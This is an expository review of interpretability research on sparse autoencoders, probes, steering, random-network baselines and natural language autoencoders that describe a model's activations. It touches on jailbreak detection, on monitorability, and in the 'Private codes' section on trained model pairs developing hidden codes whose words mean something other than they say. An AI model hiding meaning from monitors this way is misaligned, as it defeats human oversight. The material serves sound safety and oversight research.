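Researchers hope that an autoencoder with a low total has found the features the language model uses, but nobody knows what those features are in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active. They tested four autoencoder designs and gave each the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although their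 reconstructions accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in the activations.

They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs now accounted for 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Leaving out a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training does little to prevent this. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may be different for real models. But the bias towards common features comes from averaging the error, so tools trained this way on a real model could also miss rare features, which may well include concepts such as deceiving the user.

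Bushnaq, one of Sharkey's co-authors, doubts that any single dictionary can match a model's own features. In his example, a model represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, while others use only an animal's size. A dictionary can express an activation as a sum of animals or of attributes, but using both would count everything twice. If it uses animals, any part of the model that depends on size will appear to have a thousand small connections. If it uses attributes, the parts that store facts about elephants will look tangled. A commenter objected that an elephant is just a combination of attributes here, so the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq replied that this wouldn't help anyone recognise the parts of the model that deal specifically with elephants.

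### What the reconstruction loses

When researchers replace an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the later layers receive an inaccurate copy. This error lowered GPT-4's predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That was the best result Bushnaq knew of when he compared published autoencoders. He guessed that most would lower a model's performance to that of one trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute, or less. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer. To trace how features in different layers interact, researchers need several at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

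Many papers make the damage look small by reporting "loss recovered". This compares the autoencoder with the result of setting the whole activation to zero, which wrecks the model:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with autoencoder) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

In an example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, the original loss is 2, the loss with the autoencoder is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13. The autoencoder avoids 10 of the 11 points of loss that zeros add, so the loss recovered is 10/11, or about 91%. The score is high because zeros damage the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well by comparison.

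Training compute gives a better sense of scale. Each further reduction in a model's loss takes much more compute than the last, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. To convert a loss into compute, researchers estimate how much compute it would take to train a model only as good as the damaged one. If a tenth of the original compute would have reached a loss of 3, the autoencoder in the example has lost the equivalent of 90% of the training compute while "recovering" 91% of the loss. The conversion is rough because it requires a curve relating loss to compute for that family of models, and Bushnaq couldn't do it for most papers.

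Researchers who only want to change one feature can avoid the damage. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, subtract the autoencoder's reconstruction from the activation, change the feature, and then add the difference back. The model keeps its abilities, but the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture still reaches the later layers without having been interpreted.

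### Detecting harmful requests

An incomplete reconstruction might still be good enough for practical work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using autoencoder features to detect users' harmful intentions. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on the task they chose, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on quirks of its training examples, and so should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

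They ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on harmful and harmless prompts. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

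The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An ordinary linear probe on the activations got 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training examples. Probes using about 20 features fitted those examples and did well on similar ones, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to beat the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only about half the gap.

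Part of the loss came from the reconstruction. A linear probe trained on reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept, in which case the probe was combining many others. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

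One task might suit autoencoders badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on many datasets, including under difficult conditions such as few examples or unreliable labels. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, performed better on average under every condition, although autoencoder features did better on some individual datasets. Adding the autoencoder to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results.

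Kantamneni and colleagues had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline, and add that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Their experience is a reason to look closely at the baselines in other positive results. They also note that the earlier successes they knew of each studied one example in detail, with comparisons of varying rigour.

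These results count against sparse autoencoders but in favor of probes, which also work on activations. A score of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts shows that the model's activations contain information about harmful intent and that a very simple tool can decode it.

### Five hundred concepts

While harmful intent is a single concept, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two each in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the training set had 144 examples, some with the concept and some without. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense. A second test was steering, in which researchers change the activations to make the model bring the concept into its answers.

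One of the baselines was difference in means, which is even simpler than a probe. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, which gives a direction. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), the direction is (3, −1). Researchers use this direction to detect the concept as they would use a probe's. They steer the model by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream.

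A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which punishes a weakness in any of them. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
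|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and never uses the language model's activations, came within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical regularities in machine-written text, but a probe can exploit them too. A high detection score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that detection required looking inside the model.

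The autoencoder scored low partly because its features were often poorly described. The concepts came from automated descriptions of the features, and each feature was tested on how well it detected the concept in its description. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. So the autoencoder often had a suitable feature, but someone relying on the descriptions would have picked the wrong one.

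Better detection did not lead to better steering. The features chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than the original ones, and the linear probe, which ranked second at detection, was one of the worst methods for steering. A direction can separate two sets of texts even if later layers don't use it, as with the French direction in the two-number model.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe their 2026 study as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only features that appeared to have a strong effect on the output. They also tuned the strength of the change for each feature separately. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a form of further training that needs relatively little compute, but still fell short of prompting. The features were better than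 *AxBench* had suggested, but finding them took labelled data, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders is that they don't need any. Because the procedure also kept at most the 50 best matches from each site, the results show what good features can do but not how often a researcher with a particular concept in mind will find one.

They also argue that prompting can be an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to read the model, since a prompt can make a model write about baseball without showing what it was representing beforehand. But prompting is the right comparison if the aim is to control the model. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, using four models and ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess. The logit lens was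 better than autoencoders and probes at getting a topic into the text, but changing activations often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better overall.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Comparing methods on a trained model doesn't show whether the features they find come from its training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on randomised versions of several models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of a similar size. In another they kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its first list of numbers, and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were before training.

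For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features. To test a description, Heap and colleagues marked tokens in passages and had the language model judge whether they matched the description. In the largest model they tested, descriptions of features from the randomised versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, so a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a single-layer model.

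A random network can produce describable features because it turns a given token into the same random list of numbers every time, and the later layers scramble that list in a consistent way. An autoencoder can therefore have a feature for the word "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers, and the description "the word river" will be accurate. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, and the descriptions then scored near chance.

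The features from trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if their features were becoming more abstract, but not in those of the random networks. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, summarising replies from several interpretability researchers, thought the paper's main result was valid but partly due to the pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions. That fits the entropy result, because a feature for a single word is easy to describe and score. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring abstractness and including a random network in every evaluation.

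Language may also be an unusually easy case for random networks. Many concepts in language have a rare word of their own, so separating rare words already separates concepts. A chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to anything rare in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

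Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point. They compared both with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The second version nearly matched the fully trained autoencoders in how well its features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and in detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It also matched them in a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language its people speak (0.73 against 0.72).

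Training could still change the directions substantially, because the limit, a cosine similarity of 0.8, allowed each one to turn by up to 37 degrees. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions did noticeably worse. They scored about 0.6 at editing facts, and their reconstructions accounted for 58% of the variation instead of 85%. But they sometimes did as well as the trained ones at detecting single features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

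### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists have had this problem before. *Dead Salmons* describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested each of the many small volumes of brain in the scan without correcting for the number of tests.

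A test at the 5% level accepts a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with deception, and none of them has one. The expected number of false hits is

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

If she then publishes the dozen strongest, they may look convincing. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, and the expected number of false hits falls to 0.05. But the test will now miss many weak but real links. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false hits among the results it accepts.

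*Dead Salmons* repeats the fish experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and still no better than a random network would give.

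For those cases, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model. The p-value, which measures how easily random networks match the real result, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

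Probes for sentiment on trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a test using 100 random copies of the network could not distinguish them from probes on those copies at any layer. An average over a random network's activations still depends on which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" indicate the sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat probes on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it was already available from the individual words.

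The third test examined whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. A probe on the embeddings of place names, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, so the trained model ended clearly ahead of the random copies. The model therefore learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

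### Explanations as estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. For a probe, the question is whether a text has a certain label, the possible explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of texts the classifier gets wrong. Researchers would then report the error, how uncertain the result is and which rival hypotheses it rules out.

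Suppose a probe is right on 80 of 100 test texts. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. If probes on random networks average 76%, this test can't show that training the network made a difference. With 10,000 texts and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about 79% to 81%, and 76% would be well outside it.

Controls can test more specific rival hypotheses than "the whole network is random". Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers shows whether the information was already in the words. Randomising one block of layers shows whether the result depends on that block. Shuffling the labels shows how well the method does when there is nothing to find. These checks can take little compute. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some controls only require running the model once.

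The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better tools will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. Those who would judge a tool only by its usefulness also need a control, as the bag-of-words baseline in *AxBench* shows.

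The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar for an explanation, since it shows that training made a difference but the explanation could still be wrong. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, in which case more data won't help. This problem also affects circuits. The proposal doesn't call for every paper to use its notation, but it does call for every paper to state its uncertainty and compare its result with a suitable alternative.

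### Detecting and discovering

Some of what tools find in random networks is real. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. An autoencoder trained on that network may then describe its activations correctly. On this view, the mistake is to attribute the structure to the model's training. This is a good defence of the claim that the activations contain certain information, but it is less helpful for finding out what a model has learned, because the same features might have appeared without any learning.

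Defenders also argue that the baseline tests evaluate autoencoders on the wrong tasks. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), the negative results concern tasks such as detection and steering, in which the researcher starts with a known concept, and autoencoders are more promising for discovering unknown ones. For instance, someone auditing a model for fairness may not know in advance what is biasing its decisions, and so can't collect labelled examples to train a probe.

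In the DeepMind study, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while preparing the data that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the autoencoder had found. They still recommend autoencoders for this kind of exploration.

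However, there are simple baselines for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary linear probe was most active. To be worth using, autoencoders would have to find things that this simpler method misses, or find the same things faster.

A discovery also needs a separate test, because searching a large dictionary for anything interesting produces false hits. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, since exploration is meant to produce hypotheses. Those hypotheses are fairly easy to test on new texts. Of the 500 false hits in the earlier example, about 25 would pass a second test at the 5% level, and only one or two would pass a third. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The model may not have the concept, or the concept may be one of the rare ones that the autoencoder never learned.

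## Models that describe activations in words

A sparse autoencoder can only detect concepts that have a feature in its dictionary, and someone still has to name the features. Descriptions in ordinary language have neither limit, since a sentence can express a rare idea or a combination of ideas that no dictionary contains. But at any useful scale, another language model has to write the descriptions, and it may include things it learned in training that were not in the activation.

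### Asking a second model

The target is the model researchers want to understand, and the verbalizer is the model that describes the target's activations. In Patchscopes, an early method, researchers copy one of the target's activations into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and see how it continues the prompt. The verbalizer can be a copy of the target with no further training. Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Researchers know the right answers because they put the relevant facts in the target's prompt. Activation oracles extend this training to more kinds of question.

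Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic point out that this training only works with questions whose answers researchers already know. The verbalizer can also use the question itself to guess the answer. When the team trained its own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated rationale about memorable brand names.

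### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Their natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions or labelled activations. It pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token where the vector should go. The researchers scale the activation to a standard length and replace the placeholder's embedding with it, so the verbalizer processes it as if it were a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.

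The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, which is about two thirds of the way through in most Claude versions. It processes the description, and a final adjustment turns its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Plain copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore gave both parts some initial training. They cut off texts at random points and recorded the target's activation on the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read the same cut-off texts and listed the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude saw only the texts, so its lists are guesses about what a model might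 be computing, and the team acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the best ones. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, and no step checks whether a description is true.

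Nothing in this reward keeps the text readable either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction went on improving, which was one of the team's reasons for introducing it. They also use a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from what they were after the warm start. In outline, with h for the activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and β for the strength of the penalty, the verbalizer maximises

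−‖h − ĥ‖² − β × (distance from the warm-start verbalizer)

As Šekrst and Geld note, the warm start and the penalty make the descriptions fluent English, so the fluency of the descriptions is not evidence that they are accurate.

### Scores and errors

The team report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor gets the first exactly right and returns (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the errors are 0 and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, which average 0.2:

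FVE = 1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6

The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions nevertheless contained many false statements. The team ran the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out and judge the claims that could be checked against it. The description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims were right more often when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The team advise users to read for themes and to treat specific claims with suspicion.

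Anthropic released similar autoencoders for open models, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often four of them went wrong. A judge model split each description into single claims and looked for support in the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support or contradicted the text. These percentages overstate how many claims were false, since a correct claim about what the target predicts next might have no support in the text so far. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. This error is typical of what Anthropic found too, in that the description correctly reflects that the text is about someone's real name but makes up the name.

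The descriptions were still informative. A model that read only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of closely related texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. After the warm start, a reader found the right answer about two to three times as probable with the correct description as with the description of the other text. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between three and eleven.

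When they trained their own autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate in its Claude versions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and judges were different, but neither shows the decline you would expect if better reconstruction meant more truthful text.

Rewarding truth directly helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, another Anthropic study, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but with longer training of this kind the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made it easy to avoid false claims.

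### Getting the gist

A description can score well despite wrong details if its general subject is enough to reconstruct the activation closely. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model changed one specific claim at a time in a description, such as a name. If the reconstructor relied on that claim, its reconstruction should get worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%.

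By contrast, replacing all the content words with filler left only 4% of the score, while paraphrasing the whole description left 89%. The reconstructor relied on the description's overall meaning and hardly at all on any particular fact.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the method often misses claims that do matter. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts also seem to have been missing from the activation. Probes recovered them about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, against 18% for the general subject. So the verbalizer often supplied details it had no way of getting right. One of Dingeto's controls supports the autoencoder. The reconstructor scored only 0.27 when it received the original text instead of the description. The score was lower partly because the reconstructor had learned to read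 descriptions, not ordinary text, but Dingeto concludes that the descriptions do more than repeat the input.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no extra reward for halving the possibilities. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out directions helps it. In three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

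Someone monitoring a model needs descriptions that help to tell a true account from one that is nearly true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this on just under 100 conversations for each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for, and then made up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. Another model then tried to pick the true account, using only the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation.

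Some rivals give themselves away by their wording, so Denamganaï repeated each test with the description of a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of rival accounts that the true account beats, and the gain is the score's rise above the floor divided by the largest possible rise. Qwen's score of 0.615, with a floor of 0.56, is a gain of 0.055 / 0.44, or about 12%. Gemma's gain was about 25%. The same judge gained 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. When the rivals were accounts of entirely different conversations, methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58 to 74%. The descriptions were thus good at showing which conversation an activation came from, but poor at showing whether a particular statement about that conversation was true.

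Other tools did no better in this test. An activation oracle's answer gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. These results are evidence against relying on any single description, but they may understate what a careful user can do, because one activation may not contain every detail of a conversation and Anthropic recommends comparing descriptions across several tokens.

### Private codes

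The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so they could also develop a code. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "punished", and the reconstructor learned to decode them in their swapped senses. Every reconstruction would be the same, but a human reader would understand the opposite of what the words encoded. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings.

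Dingeto saw such codes develop in small transformers trained on made-up stories. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, and the activation came from a point between the object and the activity. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, and it scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on these false words. It also relied on "paint", a wrong guess at the activity, which the target model had not yet processed.

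All five runs with standard training developed codes like this. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, the reliance on coded words mostly disappeared, but the reliance on true claims remained. This is good evidence that the false words had a meaning only within the original pair.

The full-sized autoencoders show much less sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes should disrupt a code that depends on exact wording, but FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï gave Qwen's descriptions to the reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder, which separated true accounts from false ones no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's descriptions were somewhat easier for Gemma's own reconstructor, which suggests a mild private convention in that pair.

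The warm start probably matters more in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. Reinforcement learning made it almost as good at reconstruction as the standard version, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, but did not correct the bad start. Judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

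Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with extra classifiers that keep a chosen set of content readable by a linear probe. The probe can then check the verbalizer's claims. On a small Pythia model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. The method only covers content chosen in advance, and the benefit largely faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers.

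### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A description may also be true and still reveal nothing new about the target. If the target has read the words "United States", a verbalizer that detects those words can name the dollar from its own general knowledge. The answer then shows only that the input was about the United States, which the researcher already knew, and not whether the target was representing the currency.

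In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for Patchscopes and LIT. They call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first test used benchmarks from earlier papers, with questions about currencies, athletes' sports and companies' products. They compared each method with the same language model given the input text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

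They then trained a model to recover the input text from the target's activations, and answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the six tasks. So a verbalizer could have passed these benchmarks by recovering the target's input and answering from its own general knowledge. The benchmarks can't distinguish this from reading the target's knowledge, so the result doesn't show which the verbalizers were doing.

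To find out, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer didn't know. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on everything, although the target had learned the facts.

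The version with invented attributes is a harsh test, since a verbalizer can hardly name a dish that wasn't in its training data. The shuffled version is fairer because the countries and foods are real. When the verbalizer was given the shuffled target's activations, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that accurately read the target's activations should not have found those facts there, but LIT gave the invented answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest of these scores but probably not the highest.

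The study's findings may not apply to natural language autoencoders, which came out after its first version. These describe an activation without a question that could prompt a guess. An autoencoder's verbalizer also starts as a copy of the target model, so it should have all of the target's knowledge. That makes it hard to tell which of the two models a piece of knowledge came from. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) still lists the source of such descriptions as contested.

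### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would not fully test a description even if the verbalizer added nothing of its own. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, while the second characterises it by saying what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed activation.

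The two parts also lead to different predictions. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model's answers blunter. Reconstruction doesn't test this, because a description can be good enough to reconstruct the state without establishing what the state does.

Anthropic found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not what the model was doing with it. False claims on a related subject also mattered more than false claims on unrelated subjects, as one would expect if the reconstructor were responding to closeness in meaning rather than truth.

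Anthropic's steering experiments are a better reply. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and found the target's behaviour changed accordingly. The characterising words therefore had some connection to what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say the evidence came from the target's behaviour and not from the reconstruction score, which could have been just as high for a wrong description of the same state.

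Their argument is philosophical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often characterising claims are false. These claims may still be testable. They suggest editing a characterising clause, checking whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. They recommend that users record each clause separately, as a hypothesis, until it has passed such a test. They also recommend assuming that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't a finding, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two error rates are the same.

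### What would count as privileged information

Whether information is privileged depends partly on who is reading. A model's weights and the text it has read determine its activations. As Denamganaï points out, someone who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could therefore learn nothing more from the activations than from the text. For everyone else, the activations can reveal facts that depend on the weights, such as a habit the model picked up in training. Recovering facts already in the conversation doesn't demonstrate this advantage, because anyone who reads the conversation can learn them too.

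Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. One could go further and train two copies of a target on different biographies of the same invented person, who drinks tea in one and coffee in the other. Both copies then read the same sentence, which mentions only the person's name, and a single verbalizer that has seen neither biography describes their activations. If the verbalizer ignored the activations and wrote "tea" 70% of the time, it would be right about the first copy 70% of the time and the second 30%. That averages 50%, so a reliably higher average could only come from the activations.

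Bazzani and Mossing provide what is probably the best evidence so far that an autoencoder's descriptions can contain knowledge from the weights of the model it describes. Other researchers had trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing described those copies' activations with autoencoders built from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which hadn't learned the secrets. A judge read each description and made three guesses at the word. The judge's guesses improved over most of the autoencoder's training. The word appeared most often in descriptions of the very start of the model's turn, before it had written anything that could reveal the secret.

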